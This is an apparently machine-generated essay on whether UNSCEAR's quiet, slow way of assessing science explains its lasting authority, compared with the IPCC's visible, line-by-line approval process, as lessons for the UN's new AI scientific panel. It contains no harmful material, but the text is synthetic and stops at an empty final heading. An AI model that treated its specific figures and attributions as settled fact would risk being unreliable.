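# Quiet, slow scientific assessment as a strategy for lasting authority: UNSCEAR, the IPCC and AI

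## What UNSCEAR and the IPCC are and how each makes a report

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are international bodies that review scientific research for governments. The UN General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955. It covers ionizing radiation, which has enough energy to strip electrons from atoms and so damage living tissue. Its subject includes medical X-rays, radon gas from rock and fallout from nuclear weapons tests. The IPCC dates from 1988 and covers climate change, from the physics of warming to the options for limiting it.

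UNSCEAR has a low profile, meaning that it does little press work, holds few public events and has a technical readership. The Committee may have chosen this, or the public may never have taken much interest. The IPCC, by contrast, presents its reports at press conferences and aims them at the governments that negotiate climate agreements.

UNSCEAR has existed for seventy years. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a policy brief from the United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit it with keeping its scientific authority for nearly all of that time. They attribute this to its creation by the General Assembly, its place in the UN budget and its clear line of reporting, and do not list quietness as a reason. Whether quietness also helped is now a practical question, because in 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent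 International Scientific Panel on AI, which must report every year on a technology that can change fundamentally within months. Commentators have often compared the new panel with the IPCC.

### What an assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts on what existing research shows, made for people who must decide something. It differs from the review articles that scientists write for one another because somebody outside science commissions it, usually agrees its scope in advance, and expects the experts to follow a known procedure. UNSCEAR's work goes slightly beyond assessment into research, since the Committee also runs surveys to find out how much radiation people receive. By June 2023, 104 countries had named a contact person for its survey of public exposure and 53 had sent in data (UN Information Service, 2023).

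Governments commission assessments partly because they cannot read the literature themselves. Hundreds of studies, uneven in quality and conflicting in their results, may bear on the cancer risk from a small dose of radiation, and a health ministry needs to know what they add up to. Velasco and colleagues also argue that policy based on contested science is liable to be scrapped and replaced, whereas an agreed account of the evidence moves the dispute to other questions. They give the example of genetically modified crops. Once toxicologists, epidemiologists and agricultural scientists agreed that approved crops carried no greater health risk than conventional ones, the global debate often turned to ethics, economics and governance.

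A government also has little reason to trust a rival's laboratories on the effects of that rival's bomb tests or power stations. It can more easily accept a report that its own scientists helped write, under rules it agreed to beforehand. UNSCEAR and the IPCC therefore draw on experts whom governments nominate, and neither tells governments what to do.

### UNSCEAR's mandate, members and means

The UN General Assembly set up UNSCEAR on 3 December 1955 by resolution 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), which passed without a vote, according to the UN's record. The fifteen founding members included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, along with India, Japan, Egypt and Brazil. The Assembly has since enlarged the Committee several times, inviting China in 1986 and raising the membership to 27 in 2011, and the Committee now has 31 members.

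Velasco and colleagues list 31 as UNSCEAR's number of experts, but those are states, and each may send a delegation. More than 150 scientists from 30 member states and 11 international organisations attended the June 2023 session. The delegates' role is slightly ambiguous, because they attend as experts but their governments choose them. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), in its *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), describes them as "scientists" or "representatives" and puts both words in quotation marks.

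UNSCEAR evaluates where radiation comes from, how much of it people and the environment receive, and what harm it does. It does not set or enforce standards. Hattori (2022) points out in *UNSCEAR Final Report*, an interview about the Committee's work on the Fukushima accident, that UNSCEAR also makes no recommendations to countries or other international organisations. Its mandate excludes nuclear safety, emergency planning, and the economic costs and benefits of nuclear technology. It can therefore estimate the cancer risk from a given dose, but it cannot advise a government on whether to build a reactor. Other bodies build on its findings, chiefly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards.

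All 31 states meet once a year in plenary to make decisions. A Bureau of five elected officers, with three advisers, manages the work between sessions. The secretariat is in Vienna. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted it since 1976, so the Secretary answers to the Committee on substance and to UNEP on administration.

OIOS counted eight posts in this secretariat at the end of 2025, four professional and four in general service. The secretariat's allocation from the UN's regular budget, which member states are obliged to fund, was $1,022,400 for 2024 and $1,193,800 for 2025. About 83 per cent goes on posts, which left roughly $200,000 for everything else in 2025. Over the two years, the secretariat spent $101,177 on consultants and printing. Ten countries also gave $232,656 in voluntary contributions through a trust fund over the same period, about a tenth of what the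 regular budget provided.

These are very small sums for a body with a worldwide remit. The arrangement works, when it does, because member states lend the experts and the UN pays mainly for the people who organise their work. In the session described in the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*, Sarah Baatout, the Belgian scientist who chairs UNSCEAR, told delegates that it had produced 113 scientific annexes and five white papers in its lifetime. That is fewer than two documents a year. A scientific annex is the long technical document in which UNSCEAR publishes an evaluation.

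### How an UNSCEAR evaluation becomes an annex

A recent evaluation of second primary cancer after radiotherapy shows how a report is made. A second primary cancer is a new cancer that develops in a patient who earlier received radiation treatment for a different one.

The Committee plans its work in five-year programmes and reviews the current programme at each annual session. The evaluation of second cancers began under the 2020–2024 programme. In UNSCEAR's *Update on the activities of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2020), a note to the General Assembly, the Chair listed it among three evaluations started since the 2019 session.

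A group of experts then does the reading and drafting, while the secretariat plans the work and consultants help. Such groups are not large. Nuclear Engineering International reported that twelve member states and one observer supplied a little over 30 experts for the Committee's 2020 evaluation of the Fukushima accident. Group members meet mostly online. Separate working groups follow the progress of current evaluations, and the secretariat reports that progress to the Bureau.

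The whole Committee discusses drafts as numbered documents, often more than once. It discussed the paper on second cancers, numbered R.749, in June 2021 (Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues, 2022, *Results of the 68-th Session of the United Nations Scientific Committee*). Two years later the paper was still on the agenda as continuing work. When a draft is nearly ready, the secretariat sends it to the member states for written comment before the session. In 2020 it sent out three drafts on 4 May for a meeting planned for mid-July, giving national delegations about ten weeks to review them. The comments go back to the expert group, and the plenary discusses whatever is still in dispute.

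In 2023 the Committee revised its governing principles and its written procedure for preparing annexes. In May 2024, two years after the original target, the plenary approved the evaluation. Plenary approval is the decisive step, and the people who give it are mostly specialists who have the full technical text.

Approval leads to two publications, the shorter one first. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024), dated 5 July, went to the General Assembly, where the Chair introduced it to the Fourth Committee (Special Political and Decolonization), which debates UNSCEAR's work each year. The scientific text was already settled when delegates there discussed UNSCEAR's scope, its funding and the usefulness of its findings to their own countries. They then approved a resolution without a vote.

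The annex followed in a volume dated December 2025, which contains UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025). The annex sets out what is known about the risk of second cancers and the gaps that further research should fill. Outside specialists could therefore buy or download the volume only about a year after the Assembly had commended the Committee's work, and more than five years after the experts began.

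### The IPCC and the making of its reports

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988. The General Assembly endorsed it that year and asked it to review the science of climate change, the likely social and economic effects, possible responses, and possible elements of a future climate convention. The IPCC's work was therefore directed towards a negotiation from the start, unlike UNSCEAR's.

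The IPCC was also deliberately made intergovernmental. Some US officials were unwilling to leave authoritative assessment of the climate to an international body of scientists, and the US government insisted on a mechanism in which governments would take part. The IPCC now has 195 member governments, which meet as the Panel to decide what reports to produce and to approve or accept them. Three working groups cover, respectively, the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation (ways of reducing emissions). Unlike UNSCEAR's remit, the IPCC's includes response options, but its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

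The IPCC's permanent staff is hardly bigger than UNSCEAR's. As of 2020, about a dozen paid employees ran the Geneva secretariat, and each working group had a technical support unit. The IPCC's scale comes from its volunteers, who include thousands of scientists and other experts when reviewers are counted. UN agencies and voluntary contributions from governments fund the organisation. Velasco and colleagues observe that this mix of funding lets the IPCC run larger operations than UNSCEAR can but makes it dependent on its donors.

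An IPCC report begins with an outline of chapters and topics. Experts meet to draft it, and the Panel discusses it, changes it where governments object, and approves it. So before the writing begins, governments have helped decide which questions the report will answer.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The scientists who lead the relevant working group choose among the nominees, considering each person's reputation and seeking a range of disciplines, regions and points of view. The IPCC does not pay authors a salary. A team writes each chapter, working mainly from research already published in journals.

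The chapters then go through two rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most readers outside science will see. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with every substantive comment. Governments can comment in writing on the summary once more before the final meeting.

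At that meeting, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Each sentence goes up on a screen, and delegates propose changes and discuss them until no government objects. The scientists who wrote the chapters are in the room and can resist wording that the chapters do not support. Delegates accept the long report as a whole, as a fair and balanced account of the subject, and leave the wording of its chapters to the scientists. After the three working groups have finished, a synthesis report combines their results and closes the assessment cycle, the time from agreeing the scope of a report to publishing it and starting on the next. Full IPCC assessments have come out every five to eight years, with special reports on narrower topics in between.

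Velasco and colleagues see line-by-line approval as the IPCC's main departure from the UNSCEAR model. On their account, it secures the political commitment of all 195 governments but slows the process and allows some negotiation over what the summary emphasises or softens. Governments have a role in UNSCEAR too, since states choose the delegations that approve the full technical text in Vienna. But those delegates are specialists approving a long document for other specialists, while in the IPCC, officials, many of them also climate negotiators, approve a short summary that they may later have to quote to each other.

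| | UNSCEAR | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 31 states, which send scientists | 195 governments |
| Staff | Eight secretariat posts (end of 2025) | About a dozen paid secretariat staff (2020), plus a support unit for each working group |
| Money | $1,193,800 from the UN regular budget for 2025, plus a small trust fund | Voluntary contributions from governments and support from UN agencies |
| Cycle | Five-year programme of work; separate evaluations finish at different times | Full assessment every five to eight years; special reports in between |
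| Approval | Annual plenary approves the scientific annex | Delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the full report as a whole |
| Intended readers | Authors of safety standards, regulators, radiation scientists, the General Assembly | Governments and climate negotiators first, then press and public |
| Press work | Notices after sessions, a website, webinars, a plain-language booklet | Press conferences and wide media coverage at each launch |

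The last row needs some qualification, because UNSCEAR does some public outreach. It has had written outreach strategies for years, and the UNEP booklet on radiation that draws on its reports was available in 15 languages by 2023. After the Fukushima accident, the Committee made outreach in Japan a priority and planned several months of it around the tenth anniversary. This effort is still modest compared with the IPCC's, and most of it explains findings that the Committee had already addressed to specialists.

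### Durability and influence

Praise for UNSCEAR's lasting authority tends to conflate several things. From here on, "durability" covers survival, capacity and acceptance. A body survives if it still exists and holds its mandate. It has capacity if it can staff, fund and finish its work. Its findings are accepted if states keep treating them as sound, including states that would prefer a different answer.

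Any of these can fail while the others hold. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (2025) reaffirmed in December of that year that UNSCEAR should continue its work, so its survival was not in doubt, but by March 2026 half of its eight secretariat posts were vacant. An assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 had ample capacity but too little acceptance. More than 400 experts took part and completed their reports, but the United States, Canada and Australia, among others, rejected the final assessment, which had criticised industrial farming and favoured agroecology. UNSCEAR's seventy years of existence therefore show that it has survived, but are not evidence of its capacity or acceptance.

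Influence means effect on decisions, and it can be specialist or public. Specialist influence works through the people who write technical standards. UNSCEAR's evaluations inform the IAEA's *International Basic Safety Standards*, which the European Commission, the World Health Organization and several other bodies jointly sponsor. Those standards shape national law on how much radiation a worker or a patient may receive, so a finding can affect the law without appearing in a newspaper. Public influence works through negotiators, the press and ordinary citizens, and the usual example is the IPCC's part in the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

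The distinction matters for measurement because a count of headlines or mentions in diplomatic speeches would capture most of what the IPCC does and very little of what UNSCEAR does. The two bodies do not divide neatly, however, because the IPCC also has a task force that writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. Those methods influence decisions much as an UNSCEAR annex does, through technical staff who apply them.

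## The case for quiet, slow assessment

UNSCEAR's admirers mostly praise its character and say little about its pace or publicity. Belgium's delegate commended the Committee's "apolitical and technical nature" when she introduced the annual resolution on it in 2024, according to the United Nations summary of the debate. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Atomic Radiation* records that Canada's delegate called the same kind of analysis an underappreciated public good in 2023. At the Committee's fiftieth anniversary, Secretary-General Kofi Annan described its reports as "impartial, dispassionate and scientific" on questions that are often emotional and political, according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation*. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, joked at the same event that UNSCEAR must be one of the least understood acronyms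 in the world.

None of these speakers recommended obscurity. Canada's delegate wanted more people to see UNSCEAR's analysis, and Pakistan's asked in the same debate for a better website and more public information. The case for quiet, slow assessment adds a claim they did not make, that the qualities they admire depend on how the Committee works, through four mechanisms. First, a narrow mandate gives states little to fight over. Second, delegates can concede a point without political damage at home when nobody is watching. Third, long assessment cycles let experts correct weak findings before publication. Fourth, specialist readers reward accuracy over news value.

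Only the claims about unwatched delegates and specialist readers depend on the body keeping a low profile. A body could have a narrow mandate and a five-year cycle and still hold a press conference for every report.

### A narrow mandate

Velasco and colleagues make the fullest argument for keeping assessment separate from regulation. They argue that leaving rules and enforcement to others protects UNSCEAR's experts from political pressure and has helped states trust its data through periods of international tension. They even say that this separation "consistently enhances credibility".

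Separating scientific assessment from regulation lowers the stakes of a finding and limits the arguments that delegates can use against it. If UNSCEAR raised its estimate of the cancer risk from a given dose, no country would have to change its law. The IAEA and national regulators would first have to decide whether the new estimate justified a stricter standard, and a government that feared the expense could object at that stage. The same government would find it harder to object within UNSCEAR, because the mandate excludes economic costs and its delegate would have to find fault with the evidence.

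States try to hold the Committee to these limits. Russia's delegate said in the 2024 debate that UNSCEAR's work should be exclusively scientific, and that studying the radiological consequences of nuclear conflicts would only create "pointless politicized discussions". Defenders of a narrow mandate could cite her objection, but it also shows that states can disagree about where the mandate ends, since the effects of radiation from a nuclear war are arguably a scientific subject like any other. In the same debate, Iraq's delegate drew attention to radiation from the recent wars in his country, and Argentina's delegate wanted the Committee to study the radiological impact of producing electricity from non-nuclear sources.

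A finding can matter to a government without a recommendation attached, though how welcome it is may depend on that government's policies. India's delegate welcomed UNSCEAR's conclusion that typical annual doses to the public from nuclear power production are low, and called it timely because India plans to expand nuclear power.

Other bodies provide some support for the argument. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, covers land rights and paths of economic development, subjects that Velasco and colleagues observe make consensus harder to reach. The agricultural assessment that several governments rejected went further by advocating a particular kind of farming. However, neither case isolates the effect of the mandate. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to divergent economic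 interests and entrenched policy positions, and a narrower report on farming might have conflicted with the same interests.

Separating assessment from regulation also explains little of the difference between UNSCEAR and the IPCC, because neither body regulates. The IPCC differs in having a broader remit. It assesses ways of cutting emissions, so its delegates discuss text that bears directly on their countries' industries.

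If the argument is right, governments should dispute UNSCEAR's estimates less fiercely than the conclusions of bodies with wider remits. The argument would be weaker if governments disputed both equally, or if they stopped accepting a narrow technical body because of a finding plainly within its mandate. The mechanism has drawbacks even if it works. Velasco and colleagues list UNSCEAR's narrow mandate and its dependence on other bodies to act among its weaknesses.

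### Delegates whom nobody is watching

The idea that people reason better in private has a long history in the study of constitutions. Jon Elster, in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, cites James Madison's defence of the secrecy rule at the Federal Convention of 1787, which wrote the US constitution. Madison thought that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stand their ground to stay consistent. Secrecy left them free to give up an opinion once they no longer believed it.

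Elster compares Philadelphia with the French constituent assembly of 1789, which debated in front of an audience. Delegates at Philadelphia changed their minds during the debates. Elster found no publicly expressed change of opinion in the French records, which run to more than twenty thousand double-column pages, though he allows that he may have missed some. This suggests that an audience may discourage people from changing their minds, but the two assemblies also differed in other ways. For example, most French speakers read out speeches they had written beforehand, which would have stifled debate even in a closed room. Elster calls the historical knowledge in this field "mostly anecdotal" and thinks it can help identify possible causes but cannot establish their net effect.

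Economists and political scientists have modelled this intuition formally. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* analyses two negotiators who each act for a principal, such as a government or an employer. The principals do not know how skilled their negotiators are at judging what the other side wants. If the principals can watch the whole negotiation, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, in the hope of passing for skilled ones. If the principals see only the final outcome, these negotiators have less to gain from bargaining aggressively.

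David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) applies this kind of reasoning to international institutions. Stasavage accepts that openness can help people hold officials to account, but asks whether it might also do harm. His model yields four hypotheses about when open or closed bargaining is better and who will prefer which. He finds support for them in disputes about opening parliaments to the public in the eighteenth century and, more recently, the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate.

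Later evidence from the same Council suggests that negotiators who lose privacy look for it elsewhere. Using data on its negotiations from 1990 to 2019, Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, found that ministers increasingly used informal breaks, especially lunches, where nobody takes minutes, and often discussed controversial topics there. Their use of breaks varied with reforms that made the formal meetings more transparent and with the strength of hostility to the EU at home. These are correlations, but the second is what we would expect if ministers feared being seen to make concessions.

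**An illustration with invented numbers.** A delegate has defended a low estimate of some risk, and a colleague now presents better evidence for a higher one. Accepting the evidence is worth 3 to the delegate, because he wants the report to be right. If people at home see him concede, he loses 5. Holding out is worth 0. Where *p* is the chance that they see him, conceding is worth on average

3 − 5*p*

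This is positive only when *p*, the chance of being seen, is below 60 per cent, so he concedes only then. At 20 per cent, conceding is worth 2 and he accepts the better evidence. At 90 per cent, it is worth −1.5 and he keeps defending an estimate he no longer believes.

The threshold is the gain divided by the loss. If the delegate lost only 2 by being seen, he would concede even in front of cameras, since he would still gain 1 overall. Privacy should therefore matter most for a few politically sensitive numbers and make little difference to the many technical points that nobody at home cares about.

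The main assumption, built into the gain of 3, is that delegates want accurate findings. A delegate sent by his government to keep the estimate low may gain nothing from better evidence, and then he will not concede however private the meeting is. If he gains from a wrong finding, privacy makes it easier for him to press for one. Elster makes a related point about constitutional assemblies, where he thinks expertise can help those who want to wreck a constitution as much as those who want to make one.

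It is also unclear how much a low profile reduces *p*. The research concerns closed-door deliberation, whereas UNSCEAR publishes its evaluations and benefits, if at all, from how few people follow them. The people best placed to punish a delegate may be officials in the government that nominated him. They can follow the Committee's work even if no newspaper does, and member states comment on drafts in writing before the annual session, so a delegate could still feel watched.

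Some evidence favours public discussion over private. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, ran an experiment in which subjects could communicate publicly or privately. When the subjects had to compete, they used private channels to seek favours from those in power and make back-room deals. When all communication had to be public, competition fell and the outcomes were more equal. Elster also thinks an audience might have restrained the four delegates at Philadelphia who, on one historian's account, were working to benefit their own investments. Someone speaking in public has to present his demands as good for everyone, which can limit how much he asks for.

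How much this weakens the case for privacy depends on why UNSCEAR's delegates disagree. The subjects in the experiment were bargaining over shares, and a fair division is easier to reach when everyone can see the offers. The experiment is the better guide if delegates are protecting national interests, but Madison's argument seems more relevant if they are trying to work out what the evidence shows. *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation even for elected legislators, whereas Ferejohn is more guarded in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*. He accepts that effective policy sometimes requires experts to work in closed sessions, but warns that such sessions can harm the interests of people outside the room and breed suspicion.

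All this evidence comes from politicians, ministers and experimental subjects, so applying it to a scientific committee requires some extrapolation. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by following disputed passages through successive drafts and recording who conceded. If delegates to a heavily reported body abandoned weak positions as readily as UNSCEAR's do, the case for the mechanism would be much weaker.

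### Time to correct weak findings

Velasco and colleagues describe scientific consensus as the endpoint of a process in which researchers replicate results, compare methods and bring together several disciplines. One of their examples is evolutionary theory, which was contested at first and became settled as evidence from fossils, anatomy, genetics and molecular biology converged. This process is slow, and an assessment that arrives too early may report a finding that the next few studies will contradict.

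A long cycle gives an expert group some protection from this. If a striking study appears in the first year of a four-year evaluation, other researchers have time to repeat it, and UNSCEAR can return to the relevant passage at several annual sessions before approving the text. UNSCEAR discussed its evaluation of second cancers repeatedly in this way between 2021 and 2024. Its evaluation of public exposure to radiation also took four years, from 2020 to 2024. A group that reports annually would have to decide within months whether to include the study. It could still describe the study as preliminary, so a short cycle does not force it into error, but it would have to rely on its own caution instead of waiting for evidence as UNSCEAR could.

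These dates show how long the evaluations took, but not how many mistakes the extra time removed. Some of that time probably removed none, because an evaluation that is waiting for staff isn't being checked. In the 2024 debate Baatout, UNSCEAR's chair, blamed limited resources for considerable delays and said that three evaluations planned to begin between 2020 and 2024 had not started. A well-funded committee might do the same checking in half the time, in which case the slowness that its defenders value would be partly due to a lack of money.

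The argument also assumes that the subject does not change while the evidence about it improves. This is reasonable for the effect of a given radiation dose on human tissue, but much less so for AI systems that developers replace every few months. Velasco and colleagues praise UNSCEAR but call it slow to respond to emerging issues, and they want faster reporting on AI.

Comparing early and final drafts would provide the best evidence on whether long cycles improve findings. If the drafts differed mostly in wording, or if later research overturned slow assessments as often as quick ones, there would be little reason to think the additional years made the findings more accurate.

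### Readers who check the numbers

The remaining mechanism concerns UNSCEAR's intended readers. Jing Chen, who chaired the Committee in 2023, told delegates that its reports are valuable resources for the scientific community. An official who drafts a safety standard needs an estimate and its margin of error, and can compare both with other data. If the estimate is wrong, the standard may be wrong too, which gives the official a professional reason to be more careful with the next annex. An annex that confirms an earlier estimate was about right is useful to that official, but it has almost no news value because journalists need something new.

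Authors who know this have little reason to exaggerate a result. Over several decades, their restraint could build the sort of reputation that Blix described at the anniversary. He credited UNSCEAR's authority with a key part in developing international radiation standards, and he considered universally accepted standards a precondition for many safe uses of radiation.

This argument is plausible, but it has the least evidence behind it. Blix's speech was a tribute, and it does not separate the effect of a specialist readership from the effect of good science. The argument also depends on readers being independent enough to criticise. In a small field, some readers of an annex will have helped to write it or will work with people who did. Velasco and colleagues note that perspectives from richer countries dominated earlier bodies such as UNSCEAR, so authors and readers may have shared some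 blind spots. They also observe that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open communication of risks. Specialists face that pressure too.

It would count heavily against the mechanism if journalists or campaigners had repeatedly found serious errors that specialist readers missed, or if standard-setters had kept using UNSCEAR's estimates after others had shown them to be wrong. The IPCC is another useful comparison, because its long chapters have both specialist readers and a large public audience. If those chapters are as accurate as UNSCEAR's annexes, then an assessment needs expert readers but doesn't need to keep everyone else away.

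## The case for visible assessment

Supporters of the IPCC's approach think an assessment is more useful when people outside the field are paying attention. They expect a government to find it hard to disown a finding it approved in front of other governments. Citizens and other states can quote the finding back to that government if its policies fall short. Timing also matters, because negotiators can use a report published shortly before they meet, but not one published after they have reached a deal.

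Only part of this argument depends on publicity. Governments could approve a text line by line without telling the press, and an obscure committee could time its reports to suit a treaty conference. But citizens cannot hold a government to a finding they have never heard of, and a government can more easily go back on its approval if nobody is likely to notice.

### Approval as a commitment

IPCC leaders say that approval gives governments "ownership" of an assessment. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that every government had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Kari De Pryck, who quotes him in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (edited by De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), explains that governments are generally expected not to question an approved summary in other international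 meetings, particularly negotiations under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

NewClimate Institute's *Will we stay below 1.5°C or is it already too late?* applies this argument to one IPCC report. It concedes that the report contained nothing new for experts and the main decision-makers, but says the report added pressure by putting the necessary steps in writing, in a summary that every state had to agree to and could no longer back out of.

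All governments approved the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, but some still tried to distance themselves from the report. The United States asked for a statement in the record of the meeting that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. However, De Pryck attributes their opposition to a concern that others could use the report to call for stronger action, which suggests that they expected it to have influence. The United States also had to put its reservation on record, whereas a government that had never approved the text could have ignored it.

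Governments that take little part probably feel less ownership. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, citing a 2009 IPCC document, reports that only half of members regularly send representatives to plenary sessions and about a quarter are engaged in the Panel's activities. A government that did not attend has formally accepted the summary, but its officials may barely know what is in it.

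### Findings that outsiders can use

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave outside pressure a larger role. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set binding emission cuts for developed countries, whereas under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target. Provost (2019), in *Rigorous and Relevant*, argues that this shift created both challenges and opportunities for the IPCC. The IPCC can now estimate whether the targets together would meet governments' agreed temperature goal. Its 2023 report found that they would not. Chatham House's *What the IPCC report means for global action on 1.5°C* (2023) explains that the targets set before the 2021 Glasgow climate conference were too weak to keep warming under 1.5°C.

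Campaigners regularly use such findings. CAN Europe's *1.5°C to survive* draws on the IPCC's special reports to press for stronger targets. When the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg appeared before the US House of Representatives in September 2019, she submitted the 1.5°C report in place of her own statement. De Pryck notes that civil society groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. The approval matters there because claimants can point out that the government they are suing agreed to the text.

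This evidence shows that people outside government use the reports, but not that governments changed course as a result. O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024), in *Inside the IPCC*, call the organisation's influence on public views of climate change "outsized" for its small budget. But their book is mainly about what it is like to be an IPCC author, so it is better evidence of how the reports are produced than of what the public thinks.

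### The first assessment and the 1992 convention

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. The UN General Assembly took note of the findings and decided to open negotiations on a climate convention, which governments signed two years later. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, credited the IPCC with making the signing possible by educating government officials. Together, the Assembly's decision and Ripert's judgement are good evidence of the IPCC's influence.

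The role of visibility is less clear. The Assembly's 1988 request to the IPCC shows that the idea of a treaty was older than the report. The IPCC also did some of the early treaty work. One of its working groups debated policy options, and governments discussed a possible agreement mainly in the Panel before formal talks began. Several developing countries disliked this arrangement because participants from richer countries greatly outnumbered theirs, and the task passed to a separate negotiating committee. Ripert's explanation fits this history, since officials who take part in an assessment can learn from it whether or not newspapers report the results.

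### The fifth assessment and the Paris Agreement

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes the IPCC as a model for a leading AI research conference and describes all six IPCC assessments as closely tied to high-level climate policy. The second, for example, came out two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and the fifth a year before the Paris Agreement. But governments hold a climate conference every year, so almost any assessment will come out shortly before one that matters. To show influence, one would need to trace how the findings reached the negotiators and identify a decision that reflected them.

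The route from the IPCC's fifth assessment to the Paris Agreement is well documented. Between 2013 and 2015, the parties to the UN climate convention held a series of discussions, the Structured Expert Dialogue, about whether their long-term goal of limiting warming to 2°C was adequate. IPCC experts presented evidence from the fifth assessment.

The Paris decision matches that evidence less well. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Yet according to Jasmine Livingston's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book, the IPCC's speakers had often told the dialogue that they lacked the information to compare the two limits, particularly on impacts. In 2014, governments and IPCC authors had also discussed adding a box to the synthesis report's summary on what would count as dangerous climate change, but decided there was too little evidence. Small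 island states and non-governmental organisations were the first to press for 1.5°C. The fifth assessment therefore informed the review of the temperature goal, and probably strengthened the case for having one, but it did not supply the lower figure.

### The 1.5°C report

The Paris conference also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, so here the political target came before the assessment. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) traces the report's origins and, drawing on discussions with the report's authors, finds that such a specific and ambitious request surprised scientists. Researchers had published little on the subject, so the IPCC called for new studies and set a deadline by which they had to be published to be used in the report.

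The report came out in 2018, about three years after the request, which is quick by the standards of a full assessment. This suggests that a treaty timetable can speed up both an assessment and the research behind it. The drawback of this speed was that the thin literature and narrow brief limited which routes to 1.5°C the report could cover.

The IPCC's *Special Report* concluded that every such route requires a limit on total emissions of long-lived greenhouse gases. The summary's best-known sentence, which the newsletter post *IPCC Report* reproduces, gives dates. In model pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

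Negotiators used the report almost immediately, at the same Katowice conference where four governments resisted welcoming it. The European Union and an alliance called the High Ambition Coalition drew on its evidence about the harm from warming to push through the rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. These rules cover how countries report on their progress and require them to measure emissions by IPCC methods.

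The report's effect on national targets is much harder to establish. By the spring of 2021, several governments had announced stronger targets. CAN Europe cites a calculation by Climate Action Tracker that these updates lowered expected warming at the end of the century to 2.4°C. They also narrowed the gap between projected emissions in 2030 and a path to 1.5°C by 11 to 14 per cent, which left 20 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent still to cut. The report may have contributed, given the timing, but the Paris Agreement already required countries to raise their targets over time, so many would have announced something anyway. Researchers have written more about how the IPCC made the report and how people received it than about whether it changed any target. *Post-Paris policy relevance* (Hermansen, 2021) points out that few studies have analysed what policy relevance means, and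 fewer still from the point of view of the people the IPCC is trying to reach. A stronger test would compare governments' draft targets from before and after the report, along with the reasons officials gave for changing them.

*The Guardian* interpreted two statements in the report as a warning that only 12 years remained to limit a climate catastrophe. Activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement repeated the claim, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. Warren Pearce and August Lindemer, in their chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's book, consider its spread arguably one of the greatest political impacts of any IPCC report.

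The claim was also misleading. Some prominent climate scientists objected that the world would not reach a cliff edge after 12 years, but the IPCC issued no official clarification. Other researchers worried that a deadline would frighten people into giving up. Those who favour writing for specialists could fairly cite this episode, because an official drafting a standard would have consulted the 45 per cent figure and its range of uncertainty. But few of the people who repeated the phrase would ever have read a technical annex, so without it they would probably have heard nothing about the report.

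### Emissions rose anyway

Hermansen, Boasson and Peters (2023) observe in *Climate action post-Paris* that climate science has grown tremendously over the past three decades, but so have global greenhouse gas emissions. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that governments feel bound by what they approve. If approval and public pressure worked well, they should have shown some effect on emissions in thirty years.

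Government decisions are better evidence of the IPCC's influence than the common argument that emissions might have risen even faster without it. That argument may well be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and the same argument could be used to defend any assessment that achieved nothing. The IPCC demonstrably played a part in opening the treaty negotiations and in the debate over the Paris rules, but its effect on national targets remains uncertain.

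A second reply is that an assessment can supply knowledge but cannot make governments act on it. Chatham House notes that many of the technologies needed to limit warming to 1.5°C already exist, often at a lower cost than fossil fuels, but that political will is lacking. This puts much of the blame for rising emissions on governments, but it also weakens the case for visibility, since public findings were supposed to help create political will. They may have created some, but not enough. A comparison with radiation would not settle the matter, because cutting emissions means rebuilding whole energy systems, whereas a stricter dose limit usually affects a few industries and hospitals. UNSCEAR's findings might look just as ineffective if acting on them were as expensive.

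### Whether consensus makes the findings too cautious

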